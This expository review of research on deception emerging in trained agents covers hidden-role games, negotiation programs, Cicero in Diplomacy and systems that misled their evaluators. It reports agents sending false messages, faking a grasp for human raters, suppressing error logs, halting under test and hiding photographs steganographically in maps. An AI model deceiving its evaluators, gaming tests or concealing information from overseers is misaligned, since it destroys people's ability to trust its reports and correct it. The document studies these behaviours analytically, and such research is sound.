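The same reward did not always produce deception. During training, Lowe and colleagues' method uses what every agent sees and does. When the team members instead used the simpler algorithm, in which each learns separately, one headed straight for the target with the adversary behind it, and the other moved away. They never deceived an adversary trained with Lowe and colleagues' method. An incentive to mislead has little effect if the learning method can't find the coordinated behaviour needed to do it.

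### Hidden roles

Hidden-role games give players a stronger reason to mislead one another. A small group knows who is on which side, and the majority has to find out. In *The Resistance: Avalon*, three of five players belong to the resistance and two are spies. Players take turns proposing who should go on a mission, and everyone votes openly on each proposal. The chosen players then secretly decide whether the mission succeeds. A single spy can make it fail, and the spies win the game after three failures.

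If spies always sabotaged their missions, a success would prove that everyone on the mission was loyal. A spy could then earn complete trust by letting one mission succeed. Once spies do this often, the other players can't treat success as such strong evidence of loyalty, just as poker players can't fold to every bet when their opponents often bluff.

One member of the resistance, Merlin, knows who the spies are. But if the resistance completes three missions, one of the spies guesses which player is Merlin, and the spies win if the guess is correct. Both sides therefore have something to hide, because Merlin has to use what he knows about the spies without revealing that he knows it.

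Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, 2019) trained DeepRole to play Avalon through self-play, without human data. DeepRole combines counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind Pluribus, with neural networks that estimate each side's chance of winning. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments and eliminates those that contradict what has happened. For example, if a two-player mission fails, it eliminates every assignment in which both players are loyal.

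DeepRole played with and against people on a website, without reading or writing chat messages. In groups with four people, it won 60% of its games, compared with 48% for a person in the same position. As a spy in these groups, it won 67%, compared with 60% for a human spy, but it played only 43 such games and the standard error was 7 points. The advantage is clearer when the other four players were copies of DeepRole. In those groups, a DeepRole spy won 66% of its games and a human spy won 58%, with standard errors of 1 and 2 points.

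A spy that always gave itself away would struggle to get onto missions, so these results suggest that DeepRole had learnt to hide its role. They don't show how often it let missions succeed to win trust, or whether its votes misled anyone. In one game Serrino and colleagues describe, a member of the resistance kept rejecting missions that contained no spies. This apparent failure to see the obvious exasperated a human teammate. The player turned out to be Merlin, and Serrino and colleagues interpret the votes as a way to seem ignorant. If so, the votes were false signals that misled Merlin's own teammates as well as the spies. In another game, a human Merlin openly proposed missions without spies, and the DeepRole spy identified Merlin and won.

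*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) sets a hidden-role game on a simulated spaceship. Four crewmates collect fuel while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote begins when another crewmate sees the impostor freeze someone, or after 200 steps if no one does. A player who receives at least half the final votes goes to jail. Players can communicate only through their votes, which everyone can see and which they can change for 25 steps.

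Agents on the winning side got 4 points and those on the losing side lost 4. There were smaller rewards for collecting fuel and freezing crewmates, but none for fooling anyone. Kopparapu and colleagues ran the training ten times, with three kinds of outcome:

- In five runs, the impostor usually won by freezing the crew.
- In three runs, the crew usually won by voting out the impostor.
- In two runs, the crew usually won by collecting enough fuel.

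In the first group, the impostor won so efficiently that the crew had little chance to learn a counter-strategy. Such an impostor doesn't need to hide its identity, just as the hiders with a secure shelter didn't need a decoy. Concealment becomes useful when crewmates can draw conclusions from what they see, and some impostors learnt to freeze only crewmates who were alone.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained the crewmates' networks to predict each player's role, using the true roles as feedback. In runs that the crew eventually won, these predictions improved early in training. By the end they were about as accurate as in the other runs, presumably because the impostor had also improved. This is consistent with the impostor learning to look like a crewmate, but the evidence is indirect. Without the role-prediction training, all ten runs ended with the impostor winning by freezing.

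Kopparapu and colleagues also describe a game in which the crew jailed an innocent player. The impostor had stayed close to this crewmate, then fired at them and missed. The others apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired. Their mistake helped the impostor, but the missed shot probably wasn't a plan to frame the crewmate. In the next vote, the impostor first voted against a crewmate it had just attacked, then switched to another who was voting for the player already in jail. The switch looks like an attempt to exploit that crewmate's error, but one game isn't enough to tell whether the impostor had learnt to do this regularly.

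Newer studies of hidden-role games use language models. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the game Among Us, and *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolves with only wins and losses as the reward. Because these models had already learnt from human text, any lies they tell could come from that text or from the game training.

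### Rewarding agents for misleading others

Aitchison and colleagues compared agents rewarded for misleading others with agents rewarded only for doing well in the game. Their game, Rescue the General, has red, green and blue teams on a grid. Blue knows where a general is and needs at least two soldiers to drag the general to the edge of the map. Red tries to find and kill the general, and green harvests trees. Soldiers see only a few squares around them, and only red can see which team others belong to. Soldiers cannot send messages, so they reveal themselves only by how they move and shoot.

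The main experiment had one red soldier, one green and four blue. Red scored 10 points for killing the general, 5 if time ran out and −10 if blue completed the rescue. Green got one point for each tree.

In half the training runs, red also received a bonus for actions that would make others less likely to think it was red. To calculate this, red's network estimated what another soldier would expect a red, green or blue player to do in its position. If *R* is the expected probability that a red player would take the action, and *M* is the average probability across all roles, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is, the bonus is

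−log(*R* / *M*).

Suppose a blue observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldier is red, a 20% chance that it is green and a 60% chance that it is blue. In some position, a green soldier would walk towards a tree 60% of the time, and a red or blue one 10% of the time. Then

*M* = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2,

and *R*/*M* is 0.5. Walking towards the tree halves the observer's estimate that the soldier is red, from 20% to 10%, and earns a bonus of 0.69 with natural logarithms. Shooting at the general would raise the estimate and reduce red's reward, but only if red expected the observer to understand what it was shooting at.

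Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without, for 300 million agent steps each. They then tested each set against opponents from all eight sets.

| Measure at the end of training | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue assigned to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

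The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues note that blue would have averaged 0.659 using only the number of players on each team, so the bonus seems to have left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But the two intervals overlap and both include 0.659, so the evidence that red misled blue is weaker than it appears from the averages alone.

The study reports scores instead of win rates, but the scoring rule narrows down what the win rates could be. If red kills the general in a share *w* of games and runs out the clock in a share *t*, its average score is

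−10 + 20*w* + 15*t*.

A score of −8.71 means that red avoided defeat in 6% to 9% of games, depending on how many it won outright. A score of −7.21 means it did so in 14% to 19%. Red therefore lost more than four games in five even with the bonus, and its scores improved significantly only at the end of training.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was less valuable to red than they had expected, or that effective deception was too hard to learn. Their results don't show which explanation is right. If deception doesn't benefit red in this game, further training wouldn't produce it, but if it is only hard to learn, a more capable agent might learn it.

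Green, by contrast, started out honest but increasingly acted in ways that hid its role, although it never received a bonus for this. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learnt to pretend to be green, which made blue hostile to soldiers that looked green, so green had to disguise itself to survive. In the runs where red was rewarded for misleading others, green's behaviour would be an indirect result of that reward. It still shows that an agent can learn to hide its role without being directly rewarded for it. However, the measure is an estimate based on what the agents' networks predicted others would think.

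### Why a reward for deception can't show emergence

If designers write deception into an agent's objective, finding it in the trained agent shows only that the training worked. Lewis and Miller (2023) give an example in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*. They imagine a military commander who wants to move troops without revealing their destination. Their program estimates how likely each of several possible destinations would seem to an observer. Among the actions that still make enough progress towards the real destination, it favours those that leave the observer most uncertain.

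It measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the destinations, where *p* is the observer's probability for each. With two destinations, a path that leaves the observer at 50% for each has an entropy of 1. A path that leaves the observer 90% sure of one destination has an entropy of 0.47, so the program chooses the first path.

The program took ambiguous paths to its goal at 1.1 times the cost of the best direct path, compared with 1.6 times for a version of an earlier method. The experiment does not show whether an agent rewarded only for reaching the destination would learn to take such paths.

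To show that deception emerged, researchers need a reward that doesn't refer to an observer's beliefs. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour also disappears when misleading others no longer increases the reward. Avalon, Hidden Agenda and the landmark task meet the first condition, but Rescue the General meets it only in the runs without the bonus.

### False messages in a cooperative team

The best evidence of false messages comes from an experiment that met both conditions. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of agents to cooperate on a grid by sharing messages. In one task, six agents explored a map, and an agent got a point for each cell it was the first to visit. Each agent saw only its surroundings and a record of where it had been. It turned this information into a list of numbers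 and sent it to others within range, which helped them avoid exploring the same cells.

Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, trained only to increase its own score while the other five stayed fixed. For comparison, they also ran a version in which this agent could not send messages. Finally, they let the team resume training with the self-interested agent present.

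| Situation | Average score of a cooperative agent | Score of the self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team | 67.1 | None present |
| Self-interested agent can't send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Self-interested agent sends messages | 45.6 | 103.7 |
| The team has adapted | 60.8 | 32.9 |

Sending messages more than doubled the self-interested agent's score. It gained 58 points compared with the silent version, while the other five agents lost 13 each, or 65 in total. It was mostly taking cells that the others would otherwise have reached.

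The same thing happened in two other tasks. In one, agents explored only half of a divided map, and messages raised the self-interested agent's score by 229%. In the other, 16 agents had to reach separate goals without blocking one another, and messages raised the self-interested agent's score by 112%.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to decode the agents' messages into maps. The cooperative agents' maps matched where they had been, but the self-interested agent's did not. That mismatch could just mean that the self-interested agent used a different code. However, they also decoded the other agents' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered, and these became wrong when the self-interested agent sent messages. The false messages changed both the receivers' estimates and their performance, which is unusually complete evidence of functional deception.

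The effect depended on competition. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent in a separate half of the map, where it competed with nobody for cells, messages changed neither its score nor the other agents' scores. The agent sent harmful messages only when it could benefit from them, as one would expect from the theory of cheap talk.

The training method made manipulation easier to learn than it might be with other methods. The messages were continuous numbers that fed directly into the other agents' networks, so the algorithm could calculate how a small change in a message would alter what those agents did, and adjust the messages to raise the self-interested agent's score. The score did not reward falsehood, but the method gave the agent much more precise information about its listeners than trial and error would have.

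The self-interested agent also faced cooperative agents that had only received honest messages and could not adapt. Once the cooperative agents resumed training, they recovered most of their losses. The self-interested agent then scored lower than it had when it couldn't send messages, and the same reversal occurred in the other two tasks.

Blumenkamp and Prorok left open what would happen if both sides kept learning at the same time. Their team stayed fixed, while the receiver that Calvano and colleagues simulated always knew the sender's strategy. Most learners would adapt at a speed between these two extremes, like the Lausanne robots, which were slow to stop following the blue light.

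## Negotiating agents, with and without human dialogue

In a negotiation, each side can gain by misrepresenting what it wants, but both lose if they don't reach a deal. Two groups of researchers trained agents on similar bargaining games. One group's agents first learnt from thousands of human conversations, and then sometimes pretended to want things that were worthless to them. The other group's agents learnt without human dialogue, and the selfish ones sent messages that carried almost no information.

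### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate at Facebook's AI laboratory. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points. Some items are worth something to both players. Each player scores the value of the items it gets, but both score zero if they don't agree.

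Lewis and colleagues paid online workers to play this game by text chat and collected 5,808 dialogues. They then trained a neural network to predict the conversations word by word. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they tried two ways of making it pursue its own score.

The first was reinforcement learning. The program held 4,086 practice negotiations with a fixed copy of the original imitating program, and its score in each served as the reward. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the programs drifted away from human language when both kept learning. For the same reason, they added an update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

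The second was planning. Before each turn, the program generates ten possible messages, simulates five continuations for each, and sends the message with the highest expected score. As an invented example, suppose it can accept an offer worth 6 points or hold out for 8. If the simulated partner gives in four times out of five and otherwise walks away, holding out averages 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points, so the program holds out. If real people give in only three times out of five, holding out averages 4.8 points and the program should have accepted.

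| Version | Score against the imitating program | Score against people | People's score | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

The version with both methods did far better than the imitating program against the simulated partner, but not against people. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitating program, but people walked away from it so often that its overall average was slightly lower than the imitating program's. Lewis and colleagues blame its aggressive tactics, such as rephrasing the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

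### Feigned interest in worthless books

Lewis and colleagues illustrate deception with a pool of four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats are worth points to the program, at 5 each. The human values the books at 1 point each, and the hats and ball at 2 each. The program first offers the ball in exchange for everything else. When the human refuses, the program asks for just the hats and offers the rest, and the human accepts. The program gets all 10 of its points and the human gets 6.

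The first offer would have left the human with 2 points, so the second looks like a generous concession, although the program lost no points by giving up the books. If the human agreed because the program had seemed to want the books, the opening demand was a bluff. But the human might have accepted the second offer even if it had come first. The human wasn't entirely candid either, complaining that the ball was "not going to give me anything" when it was worth 2 points.

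Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this tactic but don't count them. They also don't say how often the imitating program, or the people in the dataset, asked for worthless items and later gave them up.

Without those figures, it is hard to assess their claim that the agents learnt to deceive "without any explicit human design". The claim is true in the sense that nobody programmed the tactic. But the program had learnt from people who were told to get as many points as they could and who earned a bonus for a perfect score, so they had good reason to feign interest themselves. Lewis and colleagues describe these people as "generally honest" and therefore expect the imitating program to give deceptive messages a low probability. This suggests that pursuing reward made the tactic more common, but not that it created the tactic. The planning method, for instance, chooses only among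 messages the underlying model has already generated.

Counting how often each program feigned interest could separate the effect of reward from that of imitating people. If, for example, the imitating program did so in 5% of its dialogues and the reward-trained version in 30%, reward would account for most of the behaviour. If both did so in 30%, imitation would explain it. Lewis and colleagues had the programs needed for this comparison but did not publish one.

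Another of the program's habits may have come from human text and reward together. The program sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, these words usually came near the end, and partners rarely went on bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the program had therefore learnt to use them to get its own offer accepted. If so, "Deal" was a false signal that could work on the simulated partner only because that partner had learnt the word's usual meaning from people.

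### A similar game without human dialogue

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, adapted the task for agents that learnt from scratch. These agents negotiated how to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. They could propose a division, which was binding if the other agent accepted it. They could also send strings of arbitrary symbols, which were non-binding and had no meaning at the start. Cao and colleagues pointed out that agents could use the symbols to lie.

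Selfish agents received only their own scores as reward, while "prosocial" agents received the sum of both scores. When the agents could send only symbols, prosocial pairs achieved 99% of the highest possible joint score, compared with 95% when they couldn't communicate. Selfish pairs achieved 75% with symbols and 77% without. Most of the selfish agents' messages repeated a single symbol, whatever items were in the pool.

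To measure how much the messages revealed, Cao and colleagues trained another network to guess each agent's private values from them.

| Agents | First agent's values guessed correctly | Second agent's values guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 21% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% |
| Guesses made without the messages | 20% | 20% |

The second prosocial agent told the first what it wanted, and the first worked out the best division.

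Selfish agents did learn to bargain through binding proposals. They opened with high demands and then compromised, so this kind of haggling doesn't require human examples. In one exchange that Cao and colleagues print, an agent asked for four strawberries when the pool contained only one, then dropped the demand. This resembles the feigned interest in books, but it was probably a mistake, because if the other agent had accepted, both would have scored zero.

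Selfish agents also learnt to take advantage of prosocial ones. In one experiment, a selfish agent exchanged proposals with a community of ten agents, only one of which was prosocial. It got 81% of its highest possible score from the prosocial agent, and 96% when it could tell its partners apart. This is exploitation, but not deception, since the selfish agent could succeed by making greedy offers to a partner whose reward didn't depend on who got the points.

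### Why meaningless messages are not deception

A message can mislead only a receiver that responds to it. A selfish agent that always sends the same symbol doesn't mislead its partner about what it wants, because the partner has no reason to infer anything from the symbol. The theory of cheap talk allows for this outcome. Sending a constant symbol isn't evidence of honesty either, because the agents never had a working code to misuse.

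The Lausanne robots clearly concealed information, since their lights revealed where the food was until evolution suppressed the signal. The selfish agents' symbols never meant anything, so these agents may have failed to develop a code rather than concealed their values. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, describes similar failures of cheap talk between selfish agents in other tasks.

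*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) repeated the negotiation experiment but could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' results for the symbols. It did find evidence of concealment, as one of the two agents learnt to mask its proposals and so withhold information it could have given. Under a different rule for ending the game, selfish agents learnt to communicate. The study concludes that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it.

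The same study used a simpler game in which the researchers varied how closely the interests of a sender and a receiver agreed. The agents communicated more when their interests were closer, and they still communicated when their interests partly conflicted. This matches the theory and the simulations by Condorelli and Furlan. The study also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a sender influences a receiver at the receiver's expense. One way to tell them apart is to compare each agent's score with its score without messages. By this standard, Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent manipulated its team, since its messages raised its own score and lowered everyone else's.

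That agent could manipulate the team because the others had already learnt to rely on honest messages. Human language gives a negotiator a similar advantage. When Lewis and colleagues' program asked for the books, its partner already knew what the words meant and what people usually imply by such a request. Human dialogue could therefore make deception easier, even if it contained no lies, by providing a language that listeners trust. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents would have had to build such a language together before either could exploit it.

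### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy allows a similar comparison with more players. Seven players, each representing a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone submits orders at the same time. Units can support other players' units, so players need allies, but they don't have to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages.

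*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained on the no-press version of Diplomacy without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to examine, so DORA picks out a small set, estimates an equilibrium among them with a regret-based method related to the one used for poker, and tries small changes to find better orders. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players.

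With seven players, DORA did well only among copies of itself. One DORA against six copies of SearchBot, which had learnt from human games, got 11% of the points, when an equal share would be 14.3%. One SearchBot against six copies of DORA got 1%. Even a DORA from a second training run got only 3% against six copies of the first. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs had settled on different equilibria. A support order works only if it exactly matches the other unit's move, so agents with different habits can't help each other even when both would benefit.

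Bakhtin and colleagues did not test for deception. Players could still mislead one another through their moves, for example by positioning a unit as if to attack one neighbour and then attacking another, but the scores don't show whether DORA did this. The experiment is more useful for explaining why researchers turned to human data for negotiation. If DORA could not coordinate even with a separately trained copy of itself, people would be unlikely to understand a program that invented its own messages.

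Researchers can also avoid this problem by designing the language themselves. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes agents that first imitated human moves, then improved through reinforcement learning, and finally received a formal protocol for agreeing on joint plans. These plans were binding contracts, unlike cheap talk.

### How Cicero chooses its words

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, negotiates with Diplomacy players in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that they took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. A separate component, which plans the moves, learnt partly through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour.

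Cicero connects the two through "intents", which are the moves it plans for itself and those it proposes for the player it is addressing. The language model writes messages to fit these moves. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with another player's help, it may ask that player for support.

To train the language model to do this, the researchers had to label each human message with the moves it implied. They made the labels with another model, trained only on cases where a lie detector classified the player as not lying about their orders. That model should label a false promise of support with the support the player promised. If the researchers had used the moves that players went on to make as labels, messages from players who promised support and then attacked would have trained the program to promise support when planning an attack.

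*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says that Cicero's developers excluded deceptive training data, but they did so only for the labelling model. The language model still trained on messages that included lies, each labelled with the moves the player promised instead of the moves the player then made.

Honest messages can also give away an attack, so Cicero filters its draft messages. It predicts how the other players would respond to each draft and discards those that would make its plan less successful, which conceals information without sending a false signal.

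### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Meta's researchers say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". It played 40 online games against 82 people who were not told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

The 2023 survey *AI Deception* calls Cicero an "expert liar" and says it planned false alliances in advance. In the survey's main example, Cicero, playing France, agrees with Germany to attack England in the North Sea, then promises to protect England there. In another, Cicero agrees with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both will keep their units out of, then suggests to Germany that they attack England.

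These promises look like functional deception, since England had reason to rely on them and Cicero stood to gain. It is harder to establish that Cicero planned the deception. Cicero recalculates its intended moves whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise can match its plan at first and contradict it by the end of the turn. Its planning component also supplies intended moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitates human players supplies those for later turns. Cicero can therefore promise lasting protection without having planned either to provide it or to betray the other player.

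Cicero's developers could test the charge of premeditation by checking which moves it intended when it made the promise to England. If those moves already included the attack, the promise was false from the start. The order of the messages isn't enough to show this. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* avoids the problem by classifying systems by what they cause people to accept, whatever their developers intended, and so counts Cicero as deceptive.

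Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested Cicero in 24 further games, with two to four people in each (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). This time the players knew they would face a program. The researchers used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the players' final orders.

| Sender and receiver | Messages that led to a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% |
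| People to Cicero | 1.2% |
| People to other people | 1.5% |

Players nevertheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, because senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected messages from other people as lies.

The figures for broken commitments are rough too. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were genuine, and it missed nearly three in ten of the commitments that were actually broken. It also couldn't detect a false offer of alliance, or deception that developed over a long conversation, which is what Cicero's critics describe. Cicero could therefore have kept most of its specific promises while betraying players who trusted it as an ally.

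It is also unclear how much Cicero gained from its messages. It won 20 of the 24 games, but people adopted only 10.9% of the new moves it suggested, compared with 21.1% of those that other people suggested. In separate games between copies of Cicero, sending meaningful messages instead of random ones gained a player at most 0.2 supply centres on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

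Cicero was trained on millions of human messages from a game where lying is common, yet by this measure it broke fewer commitments than people did. Tying its messages to its planned moves probably helped. When experts reviewed 126 unfiltered messages for Bakhtin and colleagues, they found 9 inconsistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 21 for a version that generated messages without the plan as input.

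## Unplanned cases in which a system misled its evaluator

In some experiments, a system with no opponent misled the person or automatic test that scored it. The researchers were trying to measure the effects of mutations, teach a robot to grasp, or turn photographs into maps, not to study deception. They later discovered that a good score didn't mean what they had assumed.

A rival that keeps losing to bluffs has a reason to adapt, as player two does in Kuhn's game by calling more often, but an evaluator that hasn't noticed its mistake keeps giving the same score. The mistake also directly affects training, because the evaluator's verdict is the reward. A conflict of interest arises wherever the evaluator can't tell success from the appearance of success, even if nobody built one into the task.

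A system can also exploit a score without misleading anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one, Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Their speed was measured accurately, but it was a poor substitute for walking. An evaluator is misled only if the measurement is wrong, for example if a fast-replicating organism tests as a slow one.

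### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University works with Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. An experiment typically starts with a hand-written program that can only copy itself. The software supplies numbers, and a program that performs certain calculations on them runs faster and so makes more copies.

In one study, Ofria wanted to examine how organisms withstood harmful mutations without letting them gain speed in this way. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

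This happened because Ofria had used the same numbers in every test. According to Lehman and colleagues, organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers, so the system let them through, and they then replicated quickly in the main environment. An earlier account in Discover (2005), also based on what Ofria said, says instead that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. Either behaviour would have let them pass the test, since an organism that does no calculations loses its speed advantage.

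Ofria then changed the test to use random numbers like those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now evolved to perform the calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

A hypothetical example shows why this was worth the risk. Suppose ordinary organisms double every hour, and mutants that pass the test double three times every two hours. After four hours, one ordinary organism has become 16 and one surviving mutant has become 64. Since half of these mutants fail the test, the mutants average 32 descendants each, still twice the ordinary figure.

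Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. His method no longer depended on how organisms behaved in a separate test.

Selection favoured organisms that replicated quickly in the main environment and slowly in the test. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they replicated in the main environment, but the test scored only how fast they replicated during the test. People supplied the original program, the rules and the numbers, but nobody judged the organisms or gave them an example of feigning.

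Halting on the test numbers fits the definition of functional deception. A low rate in the test had been a reliable sign of a slow organism, and these organisms survived because the system still relied on that sign. Calculating at random is a weaker case, because the organism behaves the same inside and outside the test and passes by luck. Repeating the random test would have caught most of the organisms that calculated at random, since one that calculates half the time would pass ten tests in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The organisms that halted on the original test numbers would have passed however often that test was repeated, because they would have halted every time.

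### A robot hand that appeared to grasp

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it.

1. The agent starts by acting at random.
2. A person compares two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
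3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward, while people continue to compare new clips.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

A person should prefer a clip that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot learnt to do backflips without being shown one. It learnt from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

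OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the training method, describes a simulated robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. It learnt to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

The researchers wanted the robot to hold the object, but training favoured whatever the evaluators preferred, and they judged each grasp by how it looked from one camera. Humans gave judgements but no demonstrations, so the robot had no example of a faked grasp to copy.

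Christiano and colleagues knew that evaluators couldn't see everything. In other robot tasks, they removed the usual penalty for large turning forces at the joints because a person can't see these forces in a video. They also told evaluators to consider only events they saw in the clip.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of failure mathematically. They compare the true value of a system's behaviour with the value a person would expect from what they can see. The overestimation error is

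max(0, apparent value − true value).

A system shows "deceptive inflation" if its average error is larger than that of a reference behaviour, here the best possible one, and it also looks better to the person. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

As an invented example, suppose a grasp is worth 10 points and anything else nothing. The robot succeeds in 30% of genuine attempts, and its failures are obvious. Without depth cues, a real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object look identical, and the evaluator is 80% confident that each is a grasp. With depth cues, this confidence rises to 95% for a real grasp and falls to 5% for hovering.

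| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value without depth cues | Apparent value with depth cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp | 3 | 2.4 | 2.85 |
| Hovering | 0 | 8 | 0.5 |

Adding the cues changes what training favours from hovering to trying to grasp. An evaluator who knew that the robot always hovered would not need them. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaved would judge its average performance correctly even with a limited view, but a real evaluator who sees short clips doesn't have that knowledge.

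They also prove a more general result for cases where each event always produces the same view. If no behaviour both performs best and looks best to the evaluator, the one that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means giving up some real performance to keep the evaluator from underestimating the system. For example, a robot might hold every object up to the camera and drop some of them as a result.

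Lang and colleagues tested the theory in a small simulation where an agent installed software and an evaluator saw only a log, from which the agent could remove error messages. If the log didn't mention a package, the evaluator had to guess whether the agent had hidden a failure or hadn't tried to install it. The agent learnt to suppress errors when the evaluator rarely suspected a hidden failure, and switched to installing the package with normal logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. The researchers varied the evaluator's beliefs and the agent's behaviour changed, which is better evidence of cause than the hand example provides, although the evaluator was not a real person.

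### Photographs hidden in maps

An image-translation program can also conceal information from the network that judges its output. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a program called CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without matching each photograph to its map. One network, *F*, turned photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turned maps into photographs. Training encouraged both to produce realistic images, as judged by further networks, called discriminators, that learnt to tell real images from generated ones. It also penalised the difference between a photograph *x* and its reconstruction after a round trip,

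‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖,

with a matching penalty for maps.

An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph perfectly, because the same map could fit many photographs with different roof colours or tree positions. To score well, *F* had to put the missing details into the map without making it look unrealistic to the discriminator.

Chu and colleagues found that it had learnt to do this. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern even in areas that looked empty.

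This pattern carried the missing details. Adding noise of only three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues also made two new versions of the photograph, each with a tree added in a different place, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* produced a photograph with both trees.

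The researchers hoped the map's visible features would carry the information, but the training score only required an accurate reconstruction and a realistic map. The program learnt what maps look like from human-made ones, but those maps didn't contain hidden photographs, so it can't have copied the concealment from them.

*F* misled the discriminator, which was its evaluator. People also missed the pattern, but they had no part in the scoring. *G* wasn't misled, because it used the hidden information. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to control *G*'s output.

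Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, developed a way to measure this effect by replacing every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which wiped out faint patterns, and calculating how much worse the reconstruction became. A larger increase in error means the program relied more on hidden information. In training, they also tried adding noise to each generated image before reconstruction, and adding a network trained to tell the original photograph from its reconstruction.

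| Training method | Increase in error, video-game street scenes | Increase in error, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 12.3 |
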